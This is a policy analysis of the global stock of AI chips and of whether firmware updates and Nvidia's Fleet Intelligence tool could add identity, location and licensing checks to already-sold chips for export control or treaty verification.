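Most of the gap between 17.3 million H100e and the later figure of 20 million arises because the two figures cover different dates. According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent $47.5 billion on Blackwell systems in the full last quarter of 2025. At the same prices as before, that implies nearly 900,000 more Blackwells in November and December than the table includes, or about 2.2 million H100e.

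Blackwells were 13 per cent of the units in the table but supplied 37 per cent of the computing power. The A100s, A800s, H20s, early TPUs and first Amazon chips made up just over a third of the units but less than a tenth of the power. An inspector who has to count chips one by one would spend about a third of the effort on these weaker chips. A government that cares about computing power could leave them until last, or exempt them, and still cover more than 90 per cent of the total.

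The H100e has its own bias, though, because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training models, where raw operations are usually the bottleneck. It has built a separate index for running AI agents, which includes memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity on that index grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit operations. The H100e therefore probably overstates how much the older chips contribute to running agents.

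### How far off the estimates could be

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its 90 per cent ranges span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. These ranges are for single chip models and quarters. When many estimates are added together, their errors partly cancel, but a mistake shared by all of them, such as a price that is too high every year, does not.

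Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and, with good reason, least confident in its Amazon estimates. It first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi, using satellite images, Amazon's statements and assumptions about the share of all Trainium2s held there. This gave about 2.5 million. In January 2026 Epoch noted in its data that it was "relatively confident" the number was above 2 million, but in February Amazon disclosed that it was 1.4 million.

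That same January, Epoch AI also raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent, but the number of units by only 5 per cent, because experts had told it that Google switches production to new models faster than it had assumed. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Epoch suggests that the department may have counted only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain.

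The database has grown a good deal since the table's cut-off, and Epoch last updated it on 24 November 2026. The stock was about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025. If capacity kept growing at Epoch's rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would have reached about 42 million by the end of September 2026. Sales figures can also be used to estimate the total. Roughly 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock would have reached about 39 million by the same date. The total was therefore probably near 40 million H100e, and about 60 per cent of it was less than a year old.

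Much of the untracked stock consists of Blackwells that makers sold while Congress was debating the Chip Security Act, so "old chips" is a slightly misleading name for it.

### Five companies and everyone else

Five companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

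Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides up Nvidia's sales, starting with the company's statements to investors. In most quarters of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half its data-centre revenue to large cloud providers, which Epoch takes to exclude Meta. Epoch then uses analysts' estimates and the companies' investment spending to work out each buyer's share, which is about 21 per cent for Microsoft, 13 per cent for Meta and 7 or 8 per cent for Oracle. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which raises these five companies' share of all AI chips well above their share of Nvidia's.

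The figures for individual companies are less certain than the total. For example, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed either number.

A government could therefore account for most of the world's AI computing power by dealing with five large American companies, all of which have a lot to lose from a false statement. The remaining 29 per cent would take far more work. It came to almost 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's total, and was spread among smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI, Chinese buyers and many others. Epoch has no full breakdown of this remainder. It also does not model smuggled chips separately, so most of them are presumably included here, counted under a lawful first buyer.

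The remainder may also be growing. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The five companies' share of its data-centre revenue fell to slightly over 50 per cent. Earlier in 2025, the cloud providers had accounted for about that share even without Meta.

Owning a chip is also different from using it. OpenAI runs many of its models on Oracle's chips, and Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, for five leading developers. A declaration by Amazon would show where its Trainium2s are, but a government would also need Amazon's customer records to find out who was training a model on them.

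### The split between countries

Most of the stock is in the United States. Estimates published by Epoch AI in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production data, put 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. On a world total of 40 million H100e, that would be about 29 million in the United States, 4 million in China and 7 million everywhere else.

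The five companies' 71 per cent and the United States' 72 per cent are close by coincidence. The first figure includes chips that Microsoft owns in Europe or Asia, while the second includes chips in the United States regardless of who owns them.

The 7 million H100e outside the United States and China matter most for export control, because a buyer can lawfully hold them there and someone could then ship them to China. For a treaty that limits AI development, the 29 million in the United States would be the largest part of the task, and the Chip Security Act would not cover them.

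Customs records are a poor way to count chips, so the country figures deserve some caution. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that American imports under the customs code for GPUs are far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because many GPUs cross the border inside graphics cards or servers, which have other codes. The codes that most countries share are even broader and mix AI products with ordinary ones. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports.

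Even so, on these figures the CAIS Action Fund's claim that China gets over 90 per cent of its AI computing capacity from the West seems too high. If China held 10 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, it had 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Beijing designer, sold about 0.75 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, which is more than a third of that. ChinaTalk thinks China rents two fifths of its computing power, and if that is included, Chinese chips still provide over a fifth of the total. The claim could still be right if it counts many of Huawei's chips as foreign, because Huawei long relied on TSMC for their silicon and on imported memory.

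### Chips missing from the totals

Epoch counts only the main AI chips of the largest designers. It leaves out gaming cards, workstation cards and the chips Nvidia sells for cars, some of which can do small-scale AI work. Data-centre products have brought in close to 90 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, so the other products bring in much less. Gaming cards are cheap, though, so their number could be large.

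Epoch's method also assumes zero sales of the L40, a less powerful Nvidia data-centre card, for lack of information. It therefore counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue and slightly overstates the number of H100s. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. The June amendment to the Chip Security Act could still cover such cards, in which case a regulator would have to consider products that Epoch can ignore.

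Several other designers are missing. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100. Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq have also sold or deployed chips. Epoch thinks all these chips together provide less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, partly because a larger competitor would have been hard to overlook.

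Epoch's totals also leave out chips sold before 2022, although Nvidia had been selling the A100 since June 2020. These older chips would add little computing power, since an A100 has less than a third of the computing power of an H100, but a full inventory would have to include any that still work. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, so its totals count chips sold. The number of those still working is lower, by an amount that depends on how long the chips last.

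Some of the chips that have been sold have never run. Epoch AI tries to count chips on delivery, before installation, but the evidence differs by company. Its TPU figures cover chips that Broadcom has made, while Amazon said that its 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a gap of several months between Nvidia selling chips and OpenAI using them. If every buyer took three months to install its chips, about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would still have been idle at that date.

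A timing check doesn't work on these chips, because a chip in a crate can't respond to messages. An auditor could still count the crates. The idle fifth matters a great deal to a treaty inspector, because a state could later install those chips at an undeclared site.

### Chips that Google and Amazon keep

The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves make up about 40 per cent of the units in the table and 24 per cent of the computing power. Until 2026 nearly all of them stayed in the two companies' data centres, where outside customers could rent but not remove them. Smugglers have few opportunities to buy a TPU because it goes from Broadcom's supply chain to Google, whereas an H100 may change hands several times after it leaves Nvidia.

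Export controllers can therefore worry less about these chips. Google and Amazon would also find it easy to comply with the Chip Security Act when shipping them to their own sites abroad, since the June amendment accepts periodic statements from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips.

A treaty would be harder to verify for Google's TPUs than for Nvidia's chips. With Nvidia's chips, inspectors could compare the buyer's declaration with the seller's records. Google designs, owns and operates its TPUs, so the only outside records are those of its suppliers. Outside estimates are a weak substitute. An inspector who had trusted Epoch's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would have suspected Amazon of hiding 1.1 million chips that never existed.

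These chips are now starting to reach the open market. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Google would begin selling TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. One million TPUs of the v7 model, also called Ironwood, would equal 2.3 million H100e. Deliveries had begun by the third quarter of 2026, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying that Ironwood shipments for Anthropic were rising. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, or 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is almost two thirds of the computing power of all the TPUs in the table.

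CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, closed a first $35 billion of financing in June for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project. Depending on the contracts, the project's TPUs could legally belong to Anthropic, a lender or a company set up for the deal, and a lender that repossessed them would want to sell them. Google could once have accounted for every TPU by checking its own data centres, but to account for these it would also need the buyers' records.

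## Whether a firmware update can add identity and location checks

Nvidia's chips supply about two thirds of the computing power in Epoch AI's count, so the prospects for a retrofit depend mostly on what Nvidia built into them. A firmware update can change how a chip uses its circuits, but it can't add new ones. It is easier to make a chip report its identity than its location, and harder still to prevent it from running without permission.

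### Identity, location and permission to run

A chip reports its identity through a signed attestation. If a cloud company claims to hold 1,000 H100s, 1,000 valid signatures from different keys would show that it has access to that many genuine chips, though they could be in any country. A location report adds a timing check.

Both reports depend on the owner's cooperation, and a smuggler who ignores a request for a location report still has a working chip. A licence requirement would avoid this problem because the chip stops working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. Licensing could also work in isolated data centres, where timing checks can't, because licences don't need a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that the owner of such a data centre could email its chips' identity numbers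 to the regulator and receive licences for them.

Representative Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting. TrendForce, summarising the same report, adds that blocking chips would be technically harder than locating them. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. Because Huizenga's June amendment doesn't call for physical changes to hardware, a technical check under the new law would probably have to run on the chips' existing hardware.

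A regulator could also combine the functions through what IAPS describes as "region locking", in which a chip shuts down if nobody can confirm its location, much as some printer cartridges work only in their own region. A milder version would slow the links between chips until the owner resolved the matter. In its later design for a timing system, IAPS recommends such penalties only after thorough testing of the location checks, and warns that the penalties may need tamper-resistant hardware in future chips.

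### What a chip must already contain

To report its identity or location in a way others can trust, a chip needs a secret key that no other chip has. The maker has to install the key during manufacture, or let the chip generate it then, and keep a record of the matching public key. IAPS proposes that the maker also issue a signed certificate at this stage, which the chip would store in a protected module. This is hard to do after the sale. The maker could instruct a chip to generate a new key, but without an older key to authenticate the new one, the maker couldn't tell whether it came from a genuine H100 or from software imitating one.

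Secure boot protects the firmware that uses the key. Before the chip starts, a security circuit checks that the maker signed the firmware and blocks any other firmware. Without this protection, an owner could replace the firmware that checks location with a version that gives false answers.

Old firmware is a subtler problem because the maker signed that too. Suppose version 8 adds a location check and the owner later reinstalls version 7. Secure boot alone would accept version 7 as genuine. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only goes up. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip rejects every earlier version.

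On a chip already sold, the counter still allows old firmware versions until somebody raises it. Petrie proposes that owners raise it when they first install the new firmware, then prove they did so with an attestation that includes the counter's value. He was not sure whether existing attestations include that value. He also notes that one faulty release can weaken the scheme for a long time, because a chip whose counter was last raised before that release will keep accepting the faulty version.

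The counter has to sit in memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is a poor choice because it is usually easy to rewrite. Many chips have eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn through but never restore, which suit a counter that must never go down. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused eFuse bits, which is plenty for a few firmware updates but might not be enough for a long series of licences.

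For a location check, the chip must also sign its reply quickly and at a steady speed. Every extra millisecond makes the chip look up to 100 kilometres farther away, so a signature that took 10 milliseconds would add 1,000 kilometres to the possible distance. A signing routine written for occasional security checks may be too slow. IAPS suggests taking about 20 measurements and using the shortest, which reduces the effect of random delays but doesn't help if the routine is always slow.

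Most GPUs can't contact a landmark server themselves, so a CPU in the same machine has to pass the messages on. IAPS stresses that the CPU must only relay the GPU's signatures and never be able to produce them. Newer products that place the two processors side by side offer some extra assurance because they limit how far apart the processors can be.

Of these features, an update could add only the signing routine from scratch. How much each feature matters also depends on the goal. Petrie rates attestation as only moderately important for licensing, since a chip that stops working without a licence doesn't have to prove anything. A location check, however, is worthless without attestation.

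### Support by generation

The best evidence concerns Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, the H100 NVL. The brief describes a security device that checks the GPU's firmware before allowing it to start, and lists rollback protection and a way to revoke signing keys. Petrie infers that the chip must also have protected permanent memory, since it has to keep the version counter somewhere, but the brief doesn't specify how much of that memory is free. Other versions of the H100 presumably work in much the same way, but the quoted passage covers only the NVL.

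Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that modern GPUs can attest to their identity cryptographically. On Nvidia's chips, this is part of confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's work even from the machine's operator. Hopper was Nvidia's first GPU generation to offer this mode.

In December 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard, that Nvidia had built location software that uses confidential computing and would come first to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. An Nvidia official said Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere, the generation of the A100. The official also said Nvidia was examining options for those two older generations. This was not a promise, but it suggests that Nvidia had not ruled them out.

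A year later, the status of the older chips is still unclear. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 for some foreign cloud providers concerns "advanced AI chips". That term could include the H100 or go back only as far as Blackwell. The tool behind the requirement already covers more than 100,000 GPUs in service, so Nvidia can at least collect reports from chips after their sale when customers agree.

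Ampere is the least promising of the three. The A100 lacks confidential computing, so it would probably need a different and weaker check. This would matter little for computing power, because the A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, make up less than 2 per cent of the total in Epoch AI's count. But they number about a million, so an inventory meant to find every chip would have to reach them by other means.

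The Mainstream's *Nvidia prepares new security system to verify real world GPU locations* reports that AMD's MI350 has secure boot, a hardware root of trust (a built-in circuit that the other checks rely on) and attestation based on a standard called DICE. Under DICE, a chip derives its keys from a built-in secret and a digest of the firmware it loads, so altered firmware produces different keys. The Mainstream is a secondary source, and its short description doesn't mention rollback protection. AMD began selling the MI350 only in mid-2025, so most of the AMD chips in Epoch's count are probably older models.

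TrendForce reports that Google already monitors the location of its own chips across its data centres for security reasons. These chips still count as untracked because the information stays inside Google, but an outside check might need only access to Google's system. Huawei, with about 4 per cent of the computing power, is unlikely to write firmware for an American tracking scheme.

The table shows this evidence alongside each group's share of the computing power in Epoch's count, which runs to late 2025. Blackwell's share has probably risen since then.

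| Chips | Share of computing power | Evidence on security features |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | 2% | Fewer attestation features than Blackwell, according to an Nvidia official |
| Nvidia Hopper, including the H20 | 27% | Verified start-up and rollback protection in Nvidia's brief for the H100 NVL; protected memory implied |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 37% | More attestation features than Hopper, according to an Nvidia official |
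| AMD Instinct | 6% | Secure boot and attestation on the MI350, according to The Mainstream |
| Google TPU | 18% | Google monitors its own chips, according to TrendForce |

A retrofit could reach up to 64 per cent of the computing power counted if Hopper and Blackwell chips can both run a reliable check, or up to 37 per cent if only Blackwell chips can.

### Trials on real chips and what they cost

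The most direct evidence that older chips can do this is the prototype described by the Foundation for American Innovation, which located an H100 by signal timing. Transformer and Dorsey's (2026) Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mention a successful demonstration on H100s. All three sources may be describing the same trial, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The prototype had a cooperative owner, and the trial did not test whether a hostile one could defeat the check or whether the check would run reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips.

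The prototype's builders used off-the-shelf software, which suggests that a basic location report may not need new firmware. Nvidia described its similar tool as a "customer-installed software agent", a program that runs on the owner's server and reads data from the GPUs. It is easier to distribute than firmware, but the owner controls the machine it runs on, so its reports are only as trustworthy as the parts the GPU itself has signed. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update to add a location check. That would put more of the check inside the GPU.

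Nvidia has been cautious in describing what its tool can do. Its first public statement covered the "health, integrity, and inventory" of a customer's GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate them. According to Infobae, Nvidia later confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. The Nvidia official whom Reuters quoted in December 2025 compared the tool's precision to that of other internet services. That would be precise enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China if the owner is honest.

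Transformer reports that a landmark server costs $25,000 a year. At that price, the $1 million that IAPS gives as the upper limit on the cost of a software scheme would pay for ten servers for four years, which might be enough to check a few transit countries. Good accuracy over whole continents takes far more servers. IAPS cites one study that used 80 landmarks to place devices within 100 kilometres in Europe, and another that needed 450 for similar precision in the United States. Running all 530 would cost about $13 million a year.

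These figures leave out most of the cost to owners. If an update stopped each of the 5.9 million Hopper chips in Epoch AI's count for one hour, and an hour of work on one chip was worth $2, owners would lose nearly $12 million in total, many times IAPS's estimate for the whole scheme. But that is only $2 for a chip that cost about $28,000, or $12,200 for an H20. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, unless updates often fail and leave chips out of service for days.

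In September 2026, CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found timing checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. This result applies to old chips only if they can give a trustworthy reply to a challenge. If A100s can't, a regulator would have to send inspectors or leave those chips out of the checks.

### What Nvidia says in private and in public

According to Foster, Nvidia said privately that it could comply with the bill. This suggests that the company is more confident than the Semiconductor Industry Association, which publicly called on-chip mechanisms potentially infeasible. MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, judged that the assurance went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Foster has designed computer chips, so he is well placed to follow such a conversation. But Nvidia did not put the assurance in writing, and Foster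 did not ask why the company wasn't already using such tools voluntarily.

The two statements may not contradict each other. Nvidia's staff could have been thinking of audits or company statements, which the bill would also accept. The association represents many companies, some of which may have hardware less suitable than Nvidia's.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons to say little in public. The Standard reports that American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company strongly denies having. Saying openly that it could locate any H100 would have made that denial harder for Chinese customers to believe. A former congressional staff member told Reuters that people regarded Nvidia as the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten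 China’s access*.

Nvidia's decision on 30 November to make tracking compulsory for some customers is better evidence than Foster's recollection, because a company is unlikely to impose a requirement that its own product can't meet. But the decision doesn't show that the product could resist an owner's attempts to cheat.

### Petrie's design for licences

Petrie proposes a detailed plan to prevent chips already sold from running without permission. The plan requires hardware with firmware verification, rollback protection and secure permanent memory. Based on Nvidia's brief, he thinks the H100 has all three.

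The regulator would issue each licence as a small signed file. The file names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts, its firmware checks that the licence names this chip, that the regulator signed it, and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used. The firmware then records the number in protected memory and counts down the remaining cycles as the chip works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence.

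Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use up in about six to eight days. Recording each licence uses some of the chip's scarce permanent memory. If every licence used one bit, 100 spare bits would last less than two years with weekly licences but more than eight with monthly ones. Longer licences would save memory, but they would also let a smuggled chip run for longer after the regulator stopped renewing its licence. A chip with too little memory could instead request fresh authorisation every time it started, but this would make the system more complicated.

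Honest owners would be somewhat inconvenienced, since a chip would lose the rest of its licence when switched off. The regulator's signing key would become extremely valuable, because anyone who obtained it could issue licences to any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to reduce that risk.

He estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, and that in the best case both new and previously sold chips could have it within a year. He expected his design to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because those had to recognise what a chip was doing, whereas his only counts cycles. He called the development estimate rough because the details of the chips' architecture are not public.

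Ansari is much less optimistic about a related idea, on-chip metering, which counts a chip's mathematical operations. His taxonomy of April 2026 sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four classes: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. He puts metering in the third class and cites a finding by Barnett and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms lack functional prototypes. The H100 already counts its operations, data traffic and power use, but its designers made these counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary.

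Ansari and Petrie disagree partly because they consider different tasks, and counting clock cycles is easier than measuring computation. But a licence scheme also has to withstand owners who are determined to defeat it, so Ansari's caution applies to Petrie's design as well. The one-year estimate covers writing and distributing the firmware. It doesn't cover how long the scheme would hold once owners of smuggled chips had to break it to keep using them.

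Infobae reports that Foster's planned bill would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. Makers could build stronger hardware into new chips, but if the bill also covered old ones, something like Petrie's design would be the obvious starting point for those.

### Owners with physical access

All of these schemes assume that the owner can't tamper with the chip's security hardware, even though the owner has the chip in hand and as much time as they need. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider protecting the secret key the main security problem for location checks. They think on-chip location checks would probably need better security than existing chips have, and they doubt that the H100's rollback protection is strong enough for a treaty between states.

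Petrie accepts that his design is open to physical attacks, but argues that they may need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack cost $10,000 a chip and ruined one chip in five. A smuggler with 1,000 H100s, worth $28 million at $28,000 each, would spend another $10 million and lose chips worth $5.6 million. That expense would deter many smugglers, but a government that wanted a secret cluster might accept it.

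Ansari makes the same distinction between commercial cheats, well-resourced groups and states, and argues that governance hardware should be designed to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. Firmware can't give an old chip a tamper-evident case, but inspectors could put seals on servers during visits and look more closely at any server whose seal was broken.

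Another approach would not need the stored key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences between chips of the same model. They rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace, ran a test function ten times on each chip for each of two starting values (480 runs in all), and measured how far apart the results were. Results from the same chip were generally closer to each other than to those from other chips, and the method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Some runs on the same chip still differed a great deal, which the researchers tried to correct for.

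This is promising for chips already sold, because the differences exist whether or not the maker planned for them. But 24 chips make only 276 pairs. If one pair in 100,000 looked alike, the test would almost certainly have found no matches, yet in a fleet of 100,000 H200s each chip would match one other on average. Somebody would also have to record each chip's fingerprint while certain which chip it was, and nobody did that for most chips before they were sold. Age and temperature might also change the results.

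The fingerprint is also hard to combine with a timing check. Tee and Happel report that each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of only 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, would make the distance uncertain by 2,900 kilometres. A verifier would therefore need a secure way to tie the slow fingerprint to a much faster reply from the same chip.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss adding a separate secure processor beside an existing AI chip to control what the chip could do and connect to. An enclosure would protect the processor and destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. They estimate that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to chips already in use. Ansari notes that a processor placed between the chip and the outside world could slow the chip down, and that nobody has yet published how much. Technicians would also have to open millions of servers.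 Adding the hardware is therefore an unlikely choice for export control, where software might deter most smugglers, but it might be worth the effort for a treaty between rival states.

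## Whether owners would install an update

Once a chip has been sold, an update takes effect only if the owner's staff install it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a test of whether they would. It was optional for about a year, and then Nvidia made it compulsory for some foreign customers.

### Nvidia's optional software

Nvidia first showed the software privately in 2025. That December, The Standard reported that installing it would be optional for customers. It also reported that Nvidia had built the software to let customers monitor the performance of large fleets of chips, but that it could also show which country a chip was in. In a post that month, Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

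In late July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The H20 was made for the Chinese market, so most of its Chinese owners had no smuggling to hide, but Chinese officials still treated possible tracking as a threat.

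When American lawmakers proposed tracking devices in the hardware, Nvidia answered, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's article *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia's denials were firm but narrow, and Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict them because it is neither secret nor part of the hardware. That might not reassure a nervous buyer, because Nvidia later made the optional program compulsory for other customers.

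The summons is better evidence about the Chinese government than about buyers, and Beijing may also have wanted companies to choose Huawei's chips. But Beijing was still objecting in July 2026, when it denounced the plan to put three export-control measures into the American defence act, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A Chinese company that installed an American location check could therefore get into trouble with its own regulators. Some other governments want more disclosure. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to reveal which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports.

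Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in May 2026. An agent on each server sends data such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud, where the owner can view them. The agent can't change the server's settings. For attestation, an Nvidia service checks the GPU's signed measurements of its firmware and configuration against the expected values, either daily or on demand.

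Nvidia supports the tool on Hopper and the two generations after it, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the later two. An H100 can therefore appear in the owner's inventory without cryptographic proof that it is real, and the tool doesn't support the A100. An owner who had secretly sold some H100s could probably alter the agent to keep reporting them.

The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026, according to CBS News. That is about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The true share is lower, because Nvidia has sold chips for another year since then. Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, more than the tool appears to cover worldwide.

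Low uptake doesn't mean that owners are hostile, because the software had been generally available for less than seven months and many owners may not have needed it. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia still offers an older tool that diagnoses GPUs locally, although it has no central dashboard. An owner who only wants to catch overheating chips can use that tool without sending Nvidia anything.

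### The November 2026 requirement

The first compulsory version applied only in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers there had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia had not made clear whether existing partners would also have to enrol, and it did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

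On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang's first congressional interview, Nvidia announced a wider rule that would require the tool "for non-US Neocloud providers", so that they could verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Neoclouds specialise in renting out computing power for AI. The rule leaves out general cloud companies such as Amazon, organisations that run chips only for themselves, and American neoclouds. It is unclear whether "non-US" refers to the company or the data centre, so an American neocloud's site in Malaysia may be covered.

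Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customer sites after delivery, and BIS needs the help. At a hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said BIS had only 11 export control officers checking end users overseas, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Signed inventories could help those officers decide which sites to visit first.

Nvidia's statement, as Mint quotes it, doesn't name any chip models or make clear whether the rule includes chips bought earlier. The software excludes chips older than Hopper. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, Nvidia said the tool verifies that each chip is genuine, but this claim is much weaker for an H100, without attestation, than for a Blackwell.

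Suppose a neocloud in Thailand has 10,000 H100s from 2024 and orders 5,000 Blackwells. If the rule covers everything it owns, all 15,000 chips will be tracked, but if it covers only new purchases, two thirds of the chips and 44 per cent of the computing power will stay untracked. The broader reading seems more natural, because an auditor looking for missing chips would want the whole inventory, but Nvidia hasn't committed to it.

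TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say exactly how it would check locations during an audit. Nvidia also disclosed no penalty for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The rule is evidence of what Nvidia is willing to demand, but until customers have had to comply, it is weaker evidence of whether owners will accept it.

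### Levers on owners of older chips

Nvidia's best leverage over existing owners is that they may want to buy more chips. A growing neocloud that needs Blackwells will probably install the agent on its H100s too if refusing would mean losing its place in the queue. An owner that has stopped expanding, or that buys through resellers, has much less to lose by refusing.

A customer that Nvidia has already cut off has even less reason to install an update. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under criminal investigation in the United States for possible smuggling, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security* (2026). Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that the listing followed blocked attempts to inspect some shipments, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in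 bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. The company denies wrongdoing, and Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware. At $40,000 to $50,000 for a chip and its share of a server, that would buy 92,000 to 115,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide. Nvidia can no longer offer Megaspeed new chips in return for information about the old ones.

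Warranty and repair terms could give owners who aren't buying more chips a reason to install the update. If Nvidia and the server makers replaced failed chips only for owners who had installed the check, honest owners would lose money by refusing. This would work only while a warranty lasted or an owner still wanted paid repairs. Congress is considering a similar limit on servicing chipmaking machines. Eastland reports that the Match Act, another bill in the defence package, would make companies such as the Dutch firm ASML get American permission before servicing restricted machines. Withholding service would probably put less pressure on owners of AI chips, because a smuggler with 1,000 H100s can replace a failed one with a spare.

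Nvidia could also tie the check to new drivers and security patches. This would put the most pressure on cloud companies, whose customers expect current software and secure machines. A laboratory that runs the same programs on a closed cluster could keep its old driver for years. Some owners who objected to the check would stop installing security patches, which would make their data centres easier to break into. Nvidia would have to announce the change, because a location check hidden in a driver would be the kind of secret tracking it has denied.

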